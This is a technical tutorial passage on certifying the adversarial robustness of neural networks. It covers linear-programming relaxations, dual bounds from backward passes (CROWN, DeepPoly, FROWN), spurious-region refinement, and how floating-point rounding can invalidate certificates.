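A verifier must check the margin of A over every other label, not only the second-highest. For example, let $c = 0.8$ and add a third neuron $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and a label C with score $h_3 - 0.1$. At $x_0 = 0$ the scores of A, B and C are $0.8$, $0$ and $-0.1$. The minimum margin of A over B is still $0.05$, so a verifier that checked only B, the second-highest label, would certify the network. But at $x = -1$ the scores are $0.8$, $0$ and $0.9$, so the label is C. Minimising the margin of A over C gives $-0.1$ at this input.

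Each minimisation should also use the difference between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues state a condition that bounds each score separately. This test is valid, but like the interval shortcut, it may compare scores from different inputs.

### The program printed by Lin and colleagues

The relaxed problem of Lin and colleagues, numbered (18) in their paper, correctly minimises the smallest margin. To make its objective linear, they introduce a variable $t$ and replace the problem with program (19):

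$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_\ell - s_j \ge t \quad \text{for every } j \neq \ell,$$

together with the box, the affine maps and the activation inequalities. Their Theorem 2 states that if the optimum of this program is positive, the network is robust.

The theorem is false as printed, because program (19) also maximises over the input and so finds the safest point in the box instead of the least safe one.

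The reference input, which determines $\ell$, is enough to make the optimum positive. Its forward pass satisfies all the constraints, and $\ell$ has the highest score there, so $t$ can be at least the smallest margin at that input. This holds for every network and every region, so the printed test would certify all of them.

In the small network with $c = 0.4$, the program maximises $0.4 - h_1 + 2h_2$. The maximum is $t = 0.9$, at $x = 0$, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 0.25$. Theorem 2 implies that the network is robust on $[-1, 1]$, but the network labels $x = 0.5$ as B.

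The mistake is in the argument that (18) and (19) have the same optimum. Write $p_r^*$ for the minimum of (18) and $q$ for the maximum of (19). The argument has two halves:

1. The smallest margin equals $p_r^*$, and every margin is at least $q$, so $p_r^* \ge q$.
2. $q$ is the largest value that satisfies the constraints on $t$, so $q \ge p_r^*$.

The second half of the argument is correct, but the first half combines margins from two different points. The smallest margin equals $p_r^*$ at the solution of (18), while every margin is at least $q$ at the solution of (19). With $c = 0.4$, the first half amounts to $-0.35 \ge 0.9$. The argument would work if the input and all neuron values were fixed, because both halves would then refer to the same margins.

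Introducing $t$ is a standard way to maximise the smallest of several linear functions, but here the task is to minimise the smallest one. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" in (19) doesn't help, because $t$ could then fall without limit. Reversing the inequalities as well makes the program bounded, but the program then minimises the largest margin. In the three-label network above, it returns $0.35$, at $x = -0.1$, and would again certify a network that is not robust.

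The fix is to solve one minimisation per competing label, as Salman and colleagues do, and take the lowest result. This gives the minimum of (18), which is never above the true minimum, so Theorem 2 then holds. With $c = 0.4$ the result is $-0.35$ instead of $0.9$, and a forward pass at $x = 0.5$ then reveals the adversarial example.

(Anyone who looks up the repair should use the optimisation problem in Salman and colleagues' third section. The formula in their introduction takes the assigned label's score at the original input and the competitor's score at the perturbed one, which is not the margin at either.)

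RobustVerifier, which appears in the paper as Algorithm 1, contains the same error in one line. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random input from the region and run the network on it to get $\ell$.
2. Go through the layers in order, computing the bounds of each and adding its linear inequalities.
3. Solve program (19).
4. If the optimum is positive, report that the network is robust.
5. Otherwise, run the network on the solver's input. If its label differs from $\ell$, report that the network is not robust. If not, leave the case undecided.

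As written, the algorithm would never reach step 5. The only changes needed are to replace step 3 with the separate minimisations and to run step 5 on the input from each one whose minimum is non-positive.

The code that Lin and colleagues ran probably solved a program other than (19). They report that the tool settled from 34.65% to 95.94% of cases either way on the digit classifiers, whereas program (19) would have settled all of them. They also show adversarial examples that the tool found for a traffic-sign classifier, and finding one requires a non-positive optimum. So the error may well be confined to the paper, but we can't confirm from its results exactly which program the code solved.

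The publisher's page for Lin and colleagues' paper has only the paper and a citation entry, and no correction seems to have appeared elsewhere. Readers can check the error by substituting the values from the reference input's forward pass into program (19).

### Using the spurious region to tighten the bounds

A spurious point also shows where the relaxation is too loose. With $c = 0.6$, the whole error comes from the first neuron, so a verifier should tighten that neuron's bounds or examine its on and off cases separately.

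Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, use all the points that look misclassified instead of just one. For a competing label $j$, they add the constraint $s_\ell - s_j \le 0$ to the relaxation. Every true adversarial example with label $j$ must satisfy the resulting constraints. The refinement then repeats these steps:

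1. Use linear programs to minimise and maximise each input coordinate and each unstable pre-activation subject to these constraints.
2. If the constraints have no solution, label $j$ is impossible. Stop.
3. Otherwise, rebuild the relaxation with the narrower bounds.

The new bounds are valid for every adversarial example with label $j$, if there are any. This is enough for a proof by contradiction, because such an example would have to satisfy constraints that cannot all be satisfied. The bounds are not valid for the whole box, which the second condition for a certificate seems to require, but the proof does not need them to be.

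In the small network, one round is enough to shrink the region a great deal. For $c = 0.6$, the extra constraint is $0.6 - h_1 + 2h_2 \le 0$. Since $h_1 \le \tfrac12(x+1)$, this requires $x \ge 0.2$, and since $h_2 \ge x - 0.5$, it also requires $x \le 0.6$. The first neuron is on throughout $[0.2, 0.6]$, so the next relaxation has $h_1 = x$ exactly. The lowest margin is now $0.1$, which contradicts the extra constraint. The network is robust after all. For $c = 0.4$, the region shrinks but never disappears:

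| Linear programs solved | Inputs left, $c = 0.6$ | Inputs left, $c = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| One round | $[0.2, 0.6]$ | $[-0.2, 0.73]$ |
| Two rounds | none | $[0.31, 0.62]$ |
| Three rounds | – | $[0.4, 0.6]$ |

The last interval consists of the adversarial examples and the two ties at its ends, so no further refinement could remove it.

Yang and colleagues give an example with two inputs in $[-1, 1]$, where the competing score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the assigned score is $x_1 + x_2 + 2.5$. The first lower bound on the margin is $-0.5$. Adding the constraint that the margin is at most zero narrows $x_1$ to $[-1, 0]$ and $x_2$ to $[-1, -\tfrac23]$. The pre-activation $x_1 - x_2$ then lies in $[-\tfrac13, 1]$ instead of $[-2, 2]$, and the lower bound rises to $0.25$, which rules out the competing label.

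The tool DeepSRGR handles the competing labels one at a time. After ruling out a label, it can add the constraint that the assigned label scores at least as high as that one, which makes the remaining regions smaller. It can also replace $s_\ell - s_j \le 0$ with an equality, because ruling out every tie for the highest score between the assigned label and another label rules out every adversarial example. The straight line from $x_0$ to any adversarial example stays inside the box, and such a tie must occur somewhere along it.

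Narrower bounds don't always improve the relaxation that DeepSRGR uses between its linear programs. This relaxation, taken from DeepPoly, propagates one upper and one lower line per neuron. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly chooses the lower line that minimises the enclosed area, which is $h \ge z$ on $[-2, 3]$ but $h \ge 0$ on the narrower interval $[-2, 1]$. The narrower interval therefore allows the point $z = 1$, $h = 0$, which the wider one excluded. The triangle relaxation, which DeepSRGR uses in the linear programs themselves, avoids this by including both lower lines.

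Yang and colleagues tested the refinement on digit classifiers with three to nine hidden layers. The first two columns of results count the images that each method certified out of 50:

| Hidden layers | Radius | DeepPoly | With refinement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 neurons | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 × 100 neurons | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
| 6 × 200 neurons | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
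| 9 × 200 neurons | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

The gain is large, but it takes a lot of computation. The slowest image took about 17 hours on the largest of these networks, with up to 96 processes running at once. The tool also ignores rounding errors in its linear programs.

These runs stopped after five rounds per label. On the smallest network, 15 images remained undecided. Raising the limit to 20 rounds settled two of them, and raising it to 50 settled no more. In the regions that remained after 50 rounds, no neuron changed between unstable and stable after the ninth round. For those images, either an adversarial example exists or the triangle relaxation is too loose to exclude one, and repeating the same linear programs can't determine which.

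If the linear programs can't rule out label $j$, they can still limit how much of the perturbation region has that label. They enclose the remaining region in a box, and the inputs with label $j$ can't take up more volume than the box. With $c = 0.4$, three rounds leave an interval of length 0.2 out of 2, so at least 90% of the inputs have label A. Unlike the fraction $R$ in PT-LiRPA, this figure doesn't depend on random samples. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, refinement at least halved DeepPoly's proven limit on the misclassified fraction in more than 90% of cases.

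## Lower bounds from the dual problem, without solving the linear program

A positive lower bound on the margin proves robustness. A verifier can get one from the relaxed linear program by adding up some of the constraints, without finding the program's minimum. In the two-variable program at the start, for example, adding $u + v \le 5$ and $v \le 3$ gave $u + 2v \le 8$, so $6 - u - 2v$ is at least $-2$ everywhere in the polygon.

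Other combinations give other bounds. Doubling $u + v \le 5$ gives $2u + 2v \le 10$, and since $u$ can't be negative, $u + 2v$ is at most 10. This proves that the objective is at least $-4$, which is a less useful bound.

### Multipliers and weak duality

Write the linear program as "minimise $q^\top y$ subject to $Ay \le b$", where $y$ contains all the variables and each row of $A$ is one constraint. (An equality counts as two inequalities.) Give every constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and choose the multipliers so that the weighted constraints add up to the objective with its sign reversed, $A^\top \lambda = -q$. Then every allowed $y$ satisfies

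$$q^\top y = -\lambda^\top A y \ge -\lambda^\top b.$$

The number $-\lambda^\top b$ is therefore a lower bound on the minimum. This is weak duality, and it holds for any multipliers that meet the two conditions. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound.

By weak duality, a search over multipliers can stop at any time and still give a valid lower bound, though the bound may be too low to prove robustness. The simplex method, run on the original program, doesn't guarantee a valid lower bound if stopped early. If it stops at the corner $(0, 3)$ of the two-variable example, it returns 0, which is above the true minimum of $-2$ and so can't be used to prove robustness.

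In the small network on $[-1, 1]$, the margin is $c - h_1 + 2h_2$. To bound it from below, we need an upper limit on $h_1$ and a lower limit on $h_2$. The triangle has one upper line, $h_1 \le \tfrac12(x+1)$, which gets the multiplier 1. It has two lower lines, $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge x - 0.5$, whose multipliers must add up to 2, the coefficient of $h_2$. Giving them $2(1 - \alpha)$ and $2\alpha$ has the same effect as using a single lower line with slope $\alpha$:

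$$h_2 \ge \alpha(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A slope outside this range would make one of the multipliers negative, and the line would no longer lie below ReLU. For any slope inside it,

$$\text{margin} \ge c - \tfrac12(x+1) + 2\alpha(x - 0.5) = c - 0.5 - \alpha + (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so its minimum over the box is at one of the two ends:

| Slope $\alpha$ | Lower bound at $x$ | Lowest value on $[-1, 1]$ |
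|---|---|---|
| 0 | $c - 0.5 - 0.5x$ | $c - 1$ |
| 0.1 | $c - 0.6 - 0.3x$ | $c - 0.9$ |
| 0.25 | $c - 0.75$ | $c - 0.75$ |
| 0.5 | $c - 1 + 0.5x$ | $c - 1.5$ |
| 1 | $c - 1.5 + 1.5x$ | $c - 3$ |

All five bounds are valid. The best slope, 0.25, cancels $x$ and gives exactly the linear program's minimum. Slope 0 does no better than interval arithmetic.

### The backward pass

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, extend this calculation to ReLU networks of any depth. It starts from the margin as a linear function $a^\top x^{(L)} + d$ of the last hidden layer's outputs, where $a = W_\ell - W_j$ and $d = b_\ell - b_j$, and works back towards the input one layer at a time:

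1. Replace each neuron's output by a line in its pre-activation $z_i$. If the neuron is on throughout the box, the line is $z_i$ itself, and if it is off, the line is 0. If it is unstable and its coefficient $a_i$ is negative, a larger output would lower the margin, so use the upper line. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line $\alpha_i z_i$.
2. Collect the new coefficients. For an unstable neuron,

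$$g_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i\, a_i & \text{if } a_i \ge 0, \\[2pt] \dfrac{\overline{z}_i}{\overline{z}_i - \underline{z}_i}\, a_i & \text{if } a_i < 0, \end{cases}$$

   and each use of an upper line also adds $-g_i\,\underline{z}_i$ to the constant $d$.
3. Substitute $z = Wx + b$ for the layer. The coefficients on the previous layer's outputs are $W^\top g$, and the constant grows by $g^\top b$. Call the new coefficients $a$ again and return to step 1, unless these outputs are the network's input.
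4. At the input, the margin is at least $a^\top x + d$ for every $x$ in the box. The lowest value of this function is

$$a^\top x_0 + d - \varepsilon \sum_k |a_k|.$$

The last step needs no solver because the coordinates of a box are independent. Each one moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the sum.

Wong and Kolter point out that the whole calculation is almost identical to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The differences are the slopes at unstable neurons and the constant that the pass accumulates. Their Theorem 1 identifies the dual of the relaxed linear program with the problem of choosing the slopes $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 that make the result of this pass as high as possible. (Anyone following the proof should note that one equation attaches the slope to the multiplier of $h \ge 0$ instead of $h \ge z$. The theorem doesn't depend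 on it.)

The backward pass also produces an input, the corner of the box that step 4 selects, but it may be less useful than the one from the linear program. With $c = 0.4$, the linear program returns $x = 0.5$, which is an adversarial example. A backward pass with slope 0 selects $x = 1$, which the network labels correctly. With slope 0.25, the coefficient of $x$ is zero, so the pass doesn't single out any input.

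### Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

Several well-known verifiers run this backward pass with different slopes for the lower line. Salman and colleagues show how a single formula covers them.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so $\alpha = \overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$. Wong and Kolter fix the same slope in practice instead of searching for the best one. The two methods compute identical pre-activation bounds, although Fast-Lin starts from lines and Wong and Kolter start from multipliers. Using the same slope for both lines reduces computation because the new coefficient no longer depends on the sign of the old one, so one set of matrix products works for all the labels and for both upper and lower bounds.

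CROWN and DeepPoly allow the two lines to have different slopes and choose the lower slope separately for each neuron. DeepPoly uses a lower slope of 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. Salman and colleagues report that this freedom gives better results than parallel lines, though not in every case.

In the small network, the second neuron's pre-activation lies in $[-1.5, 0.5]$. Fast-Lin's slope is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, which is the best possible here, and DeepPoly's slope is 0, which gives the weaker bound $c - 1$. Fast-Lin's slope is not optimal at every radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, it is about 0.083 and gives the bound $c - 0.583$. Slope 0 gives $c - 0.6$, and the best slope, still 0.25, gives $c - 0.55$.

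The ranking of the slopes can also reverse for another competing label. Suppose label C always has a score of zero, so the margin of A over C is $c + 2h_2$, with a true minimum of $c$. Slope 0 gives a lower bound of exactly $c$, while slope 0.25 gives $c - 0.75$. The best slope differs between the two labels even though the pre-activation interval is the same, so no fixed rule based only on that interval can choose the best slope for both.

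Gradient steps, as in α-CROWN, can adapt the slopes to each label. In the small network, if the slope starts at 0, each increase of 0.01 raises the bound by 0.01 until the bound reaches $c - 0.75$. The verifier has to keep every slope between 0 and 1, and can then stop as soon as the bound is positive.

### Pre-activation bounds from the same pass

The lines depend on the pre-activation bounds, which the backward pass can also compute. A neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, just as the margin is. Starting the pass from that function gives a lower bound on the pre-activation, and starting from its negative gives an upper bound. The verifier does this for the second layer, uses the results to draw that layer's lines, and moves on to the third.

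For the hypothetical neuron that receives $h_1 - h_2$, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bounds on $h_1 - h_2$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $[-0.5, 1]$ |
| Backward pass, parallel lines | $[-0.5, 0.875]$ |
| Backward pass, best slopes | $[-0.25, 0.75]$ |
| Linear programs | $[-0.25, 0.75]$ |
| True range | $[0, 0.5]$ |

The difference grows with depth. Wong and Kolter give an example of a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, using a radius of 0.05. The true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. The triangle relaxation came close to this range, while interval arithmetic gave $-11.68$ to $13.47$. Interval arithmetic replaces every neuron with a plain range, including the stable neurons that the backward pass treats exactly.

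These bounds take up most of the computing time. A verifier needs one pass per competing label for the final margin, but it also needs passes for every neuron after the first layer. Wong and Kolter can reuse much of the work between neurons because the slopes in their method are fixed, but they still describe computing the bounds as the part that scales worst.

### When the best slopes reach the linear program's minimum

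If a linear program has a minimum, the bound from the best multipliers equals it. This property is called strong duality, and weak duality alone doesn't guarantee it. Salman and colleagues extend strong duality in their Theorem 4.1 to relaxations with curved sides, such as the tightest convex region around the sigmoid. They assume that the functions enclosing each activation have a finite Lipschitz constant on the pre-activation interval, meaning that their slopes are bounded. Straight lines, ReLU and the sigmoid meet this condition, but a square root on an interval that starts at zero doesn't, because its slope grows without limit near zero.

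Strong duality is about all admissible multipliers, but the backward pass doesn't try all of them. For each neuron, it uses either the upper line or the lower lines, never both. This occasionally weakens the bound, because a point of the triangle can lie on both an upper and a lower line, at the two corners where they meet. Wong and Kolter argue that the restriction loses nothing because no point can lie on both, but this overlooks the corners.

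Suppose the small network has a further neuron $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_3)$ with $z_3 = h_1 - h_2 - 0.25$, and the margin is $k - h_3$ for some constant $k$. The true range of $z_3$ is $[-0.25, 0.25]$, while the triangles of the first two neurons allow $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If an exact method has supplied the true range, the upper line is $h_3 \le \tfrac12(z_3 + 0.25)$. Together with $h_3 \ge z_3$, this line forces $z_3$ and $h_3$ to be at most $0.25$, so the linear program's minimum is $k - 0.25$. The backward pass uses only the upper line, because the coefficient of $h_3$ is negative. It then bounds $z_3$ from the earlier lines, which give at best $z_3 \le 0.5$, so its best lower bound on the margin is $k - 0.375$.

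The backward pass with the best slopes gives exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation if every neuron's pre-activation bounds are held fixed and are at least as wide as the range that the box and the earlier inequalities allow. The upper line then lies above the lower lines at every point that the earlier constraints permit, so putting weight on both could only reduce the bound. Interval arithmetic, the backward pass and linear programs over the earlier layers all produce bounds this wide. Bounds from random samples or from an exact method may be narrower, and then the linear program can give a better bound than the backward pass.

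The pre-activation bounds need not stay fixed. If the verifier also improves the slopes while computing these bounds, the triangles shrink, and the final lower bound can exceed the minimum of the original linear program. As with all these methods, it still can't exceed what the tightest relaxation of each layer allows.

### When an LP solver is unnecessary

Finding the best slopes may take many passes. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, identify a case where a single pass is enough. They prove that CROWN's result is already the exact minimum of a linear program under three conditions:

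- The linear program has one upper and one lower line for each neuron.
- CROWN uses the same lines as the linear program.
- Each method uses one consistent set of lines for every bound it computes, including all the pre-activation bounds.

Under these conditions an LP solver would spend its time recomputing a number that the backward pass already has.

Lyu and colleagues observed different results from the two methods when the third condition failed. This can happen at the neuron $h_3$. Suppose the verifier computes bounds of $[-0.5, 0.5]$ on $z_3$ with the best slopes, which include $h_2 \ge \tfrac12(x - 0.5)$, and then uses $h_2 \ge 0$ in the final pass. The final pass can only show that $z_3 \le 0.75$, so it returns $k - 0.625$. A linear program with the same final lines also contains the constraint $z_3 \le 0.5$, so it returns $k - 0.5$.

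The theorem doesn't cover the triangle relaxation, which has two lower lines for each unstable neuron. In the small network, slope 0 gives the bound $c - 1$, which is the exact minimum when $h_2 \ge 0$ is the only lower line. The minimum under the triangle relaxation is higher, at $c - 0.75$.

Lyu and colleagues prove that tightening consistent lines can never loosen the final bound, because it only removes points from the linear program. Without consistency, a tighter line sometimes makes the final bound worse.

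Nevertheless, their own method, FROWN, deliberately gives up consistency because different bounds need different slopes. In the small network, the best slope for the second neuron is 0.25 when bounding the margin of A over B, and 0.5 when bounding $h_1 - h_2$ from above. FROWN adjusts the lines separately for each neuron it bounds, using gradient steps. Slopes from successive layers are multiplied together, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the search is generally not convex in networks with more than two layers, so gradient steps may miss the best slopes.

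### Training a network against its own bound

The bound from a backward pass is easy to differentiate with respect to the network's weights, unlike the answer from an ordinary LP solver. Wong and Kolter use this to train networks by minimising an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the box around each training image, rather than the loss at the image itself.

They tested a convolutional digit classifier at a radius of 0.1. The certified error is the percentage of test images without a certificate for the correct label, so the error under the strongest possible attack lies between the last two columns:

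| Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Against the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The bound certified nothing for the ordinary network at this radius. For correctly labelled images, the lower bound on the distance to the nearest label change was around 0.007, compared with 0.1 after training against the bound. This training also made the relaxation more accurate, because it left few neurons unstable.

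Training with these bounds slightly increased test error and took much longer. Training one network took about five hours on a single graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Solving a linear program for every image and label at every step would have been infeasible.

### What each approach costs

A backward pass consists of matrix multiplications. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 500 neurons, one pass takes about 1.6 million multiplications for each competing label. The linear program for the same network has 6,784 variables, and the solver has to update a candidate solution many times.

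Lyu and colleagues timed FROWN against Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, on the same processor. The linear programs had two lower lines per ReLU neuron, and up to three lines on each side of a sigmoid. These are average certified radii and times per image for some of the digit classifiers:

| Network | CROWN radius | FROWN radius | LP radius | FROWN time | LP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
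| ReLU, 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| ReLU, 7 layers of 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | – | 45 s | over 10,000 s |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 | 13 s | 1,319 s |

On the ReLU networks where both methods finished, the linear program certified a radius at most about 3% larger than FROWN's. On the sigmoid network, FROWN certified the larger radius in a hundredth of the time, presumably because it could adjust its bounding lines while the linear program used a few fixed ones.

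These networks are tiny. On larger CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues found the LP-based method unusable. FROWN's $\ell_\infty$ radii on those classifiers were 1% to 9% larger than CROWN's with ReLU activations, and 18% to 38% larger with sigmoid activations.

The LP solver wasn't always more precise. In one test with $\ell_2$ distance, its average radius was 23% smaller than CROWN's. Lyu and colleagues suggest that Gurobi may not have converged to the optimum, or that the random choice of images distorted the averages.

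Weng and colleagues also report that their fast methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster than LP-based ones on larger networks, with bounds that differed from the LP-based bounds by at most 35% and usually by about 10%. Their methods handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the pre-activation bounds, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

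Adjusting slopes adds running time, as it did for α-CROWN in the sigmoid test of Kern and colleagues. It therefore makes sense to try fixed slopes first and adjust them only for the images that remain undecided.

Recent work mostly relies on bound propagation with adjustable slopes. Chevalier and colleagues (2025) and Kern and colleagues (2026) both used α-CROWN as the baseline to improve on, and the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues feeds its bounds into a propagation-based verifier. Bound propagation runs well on graphics processors, which are built for matrix multiplication, and its multipliers extend naturally to the constraints that case splits add. LP solvers remain useful for constraints that a single pair of lines can't express, as in DeepSRGR's refinement of the spurious region.

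## Whether the certificate holds for the network as it runs

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of nearly every operation. Rounding can invalidate a certificate in three places: the LP solver, the verifier's calculation of bounds, and the deployed network, which computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

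These errors are usually tiny and won't overturn a minimum margin of 0.05. But the minimum is often close to zero near the certified radius. In the small network with $c = 0.4$, the minimum near this radius is $0.4 - \varepsilon$, and binary search pushes $\varepsilon$ towards 0.4. At $\varepsilon = 0.4000005$, the box contains adversarial examples, but the minimum is only $-0.0000005$.

### Solver tolerance

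LP solvers accept a solution that meets their conditions to within a tolerance, typically about $10^{-6}$. Part of this tolerance allows small violations of the program's own constraints. This enlarges the allowed set and so tends to lower the minimum, which is the safe direction for an error.

The optimality tolerance is the dangerous one because it can make the reported minimum too high. A solver may stop while some variable could still lower the objective by $10^{-6}$ per unit. If that variable can move by 1, the error can reach $10^{-6}$, enough to turn $-0.0000005$ into a positive number. In a deep network with loose interval bounds, a variable might have a range of 100,000, and the error could then reach 0.1.

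Neumaier and Shcherbina, in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, give a harmless-looking problem on which many leading mixed-integer solvers return wrong answers, and note that such failures can occur even when all the coefficients are small integers. DeepSRGR rules out a label when its constraints have no solution, so a solver that wrongly reported "infeasible" would make it rule out a label without justification.

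### A safe bound from approximate multipliers

The remedy of Neumaier and Shcherbina is to ignore the reported minimum and recompute a bound from the solver's multipliers. Weak duality requires the weighted constraints to cancel the objective exactly, but the solver's multipliers do this only approximately and leave a residual $r = q + A^\top\lambda$. If each variable $y_i$ lies between $\underline{y}_i$ and $\overline{y}_i$, then

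$$q^\top y = r^\top y - \lambda^\top A y \;\ge\; -\lambda^\top b + \sum_i \min(r_i\,\underline{y}_i,\; r_i\,\overline{y}_i).$$

The sum is the most that the residual can lower the objective. The inequality holds for any non-negative $\lambda$, however inaccurate.

As an example, take the two-variable program from the beginning with a different constant:

$$\text{minimise } 7.97 - u - 2v \quad \text{subject to} \quad u + v \le 5, \quad v \le 3,$$

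where $u$ lies in $[0, 4]$ and $v$ in $[0, 3]$. The true minimum is $-0.03$. The exact multipliers are 1 and 1, but suppose the solver returns 0.99 and 1.

1. The weighted constraints add up to $0.99u + 1.99v \le 7.95$.
2. Treating the left side as if it were $u + 2v$ gives a lower bound of $7.97 - 7.95 = 0.02$. This would be a false certificate.
3. The residual is $-0.01u - 0.01v$, which is lowest at $u = 4$, $v = 3$, where it equals $-0.07$.
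4. The safe bound is $0.02 - 0.07 = -0.05$, so the case stays undecided.

If the constant is 8.1, the true minimum is 0.1. The same multipliers give a safe bound of 0.08, so the proof succeeds even though the multipliers are wrong.

This calculation needs rounding too, but the verifier can choose the direction by setting the processor to round each result up or each result down, which is called directed rounding. Suppose the machine in the second case keeps only one decimal. It has to round $4.95$ up to $5.0$ and $0.07$ up to $0.1$, because the formula subtracts both, and the bound becomes $8.1 - 8.0 - 0.1 = 0$. This bound is still valid, but it no longer proves the result. Exact fractions would keep the 0.08, but the arithmetic would be slower.

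The method requires every variable to have proven bounds of reasonable size. Network verification meets this condition easily, because the box bounds the inputs and the pre-activation bounds limit everything else. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, says the method takes $O(n^2)$ operations, which is few compared with solving the program. The backward pass in bound propagation ends with a similar step, which takes the worst case of the remaining input coefficients over the box.

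Another option is to repair the multipliers by adjusting them until they satisfy the dual conditions exactly. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a method for this that takes less time than solving a sequence of linear programs in exact arithmetic.

Safe bounds are easy to get wrong, however. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina had published in 2004. They tested both versions on a small stock-portfolio problem and on the same problem with its objective negated:

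| Problem | True minimum | Bound as published | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14,666.67 | −30,333.34 | 14,526.39 |
| Negated | −18,000 | −3,022.57 | −18,962.81 |

The published formula gives a useless bound in the first row and a false one in the second. Guilbeau and colleagues list more than 30 works that cite the paper, none of which had reported the mistake. Guilbeau's group noticed it only because their own software produced contradictory results. They also warn that solvers use different sign conventions for multipliers, so even the correct formula can fail when someone connects it to a new solver.

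### Rounding in the verifier's bounds

A safe bound holds for the network only if the program's constraints do, and the verifier computes those in floating point as well. For an unstable ReLU neuron on $[-2, 1]$, the upper line is $h \le \tfrac13(z + 2)$. Rounding the slope to the nearest two-decimal value gives $0.33$, which limits $h$ to $0.99$ at $z = 1$, where the true output is 1. The program then excludes a real forward pass. If the neuron has a weight of 100 in the next layer, this error of 0.01 can raise the lower bound on the margin by 1.

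To avoid this, the verifier has to round outward, moving lower bounds down, upper bounds up, and each line away from the curve it encloses. Here the slope becomes $0.34$, which gives $h \le 1.02$ at $z = 1$. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, where PyRAT runs its larger analyses.

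### The deployed network is a different function

Safe bounds and outward rounding make the proof correct for the network as a function on real numbers, but the device that runs the network also rounds its calculations.

Suppose we give the small network two more neurons whose output is always $M = 2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, and change the scores to

$$\text{score A} = M + h_1 - M + 0.5, \qquad \text{score B} = h_1.$$

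In exact arithmetic, the margin is 0.5 for every input. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, consecutive numbers just above $M$ are 2 apart, so $M + h_1$ rounds to $M$ whenever $h_1$ is at most 1. A program that adds from left to right then gets a score of 0.5 for A throughout $[-1, 1]$. At $x = 0.8$, the score for B is 0.8, so the label is B.

If the program subtracts the two large constants first, score A is 1.3 and the label is A. In 64-bit double precision, the label is A in either order. The label therefore depends on the precision and the order of addition, which the network's equations do not specify.

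A verifier that works in double precision and rounds outward would certify this network, but its proof would be correct only for real numbers and false for the single-precision device. Outward-rounded intervals enclose the device's result if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order at the same precision. In single precision, the interval for $M + h_1 - M$ is $[0, 2]$, which contains the device's value of 0. The double-precision verifier computes a narrower interval around the exact value, which can exclude the device's result.

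Matching the order of additions is hard. Graphics processors divide a long sum among many units, and the order can vary with the chip, the software version and sometimes the run. Four terms can be added in 15 ways that may round differently. For 784 terms, the number of ways has more than 2,000 digits, so a verifier can't check them one by one.

The verifier can instead use an error bound that holds for every order of addition. Rounding multiplies the result of each addition by a factor between $1 - u$ and $1 + u$, where the unit roundoff $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision and $0.0005$ in the 16-bit format float16. A sum of $n$ terms $t_i$ is then wrong by at most roughly $(n - 1)\,u \sum_i |t_i|$. For score A this bound is about 6, far more than the margin of 0.5, so a verifier that allowed for it would refuse the certificate.

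For ordinary weights in single precision, the same kind of bound on rounding error is much smaller. For a weighted sum of 784 pixels, it is about 0.005% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, compared with more than a third in float16. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that.

### False certificates in practice

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. This matters when whoever supplies a network has a reason to deceive whoever verifies it.

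Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a complete verifier can wrongly declare an input robust even when nobody has tampered with the network. For a pretrained network, they searched for inputs whose distance from the nearest label change is almost exactly $\varepsilon$, where the smallest rounding error can change the verdict. They also constructed networks that lead an incomplete verifier to wrong results.

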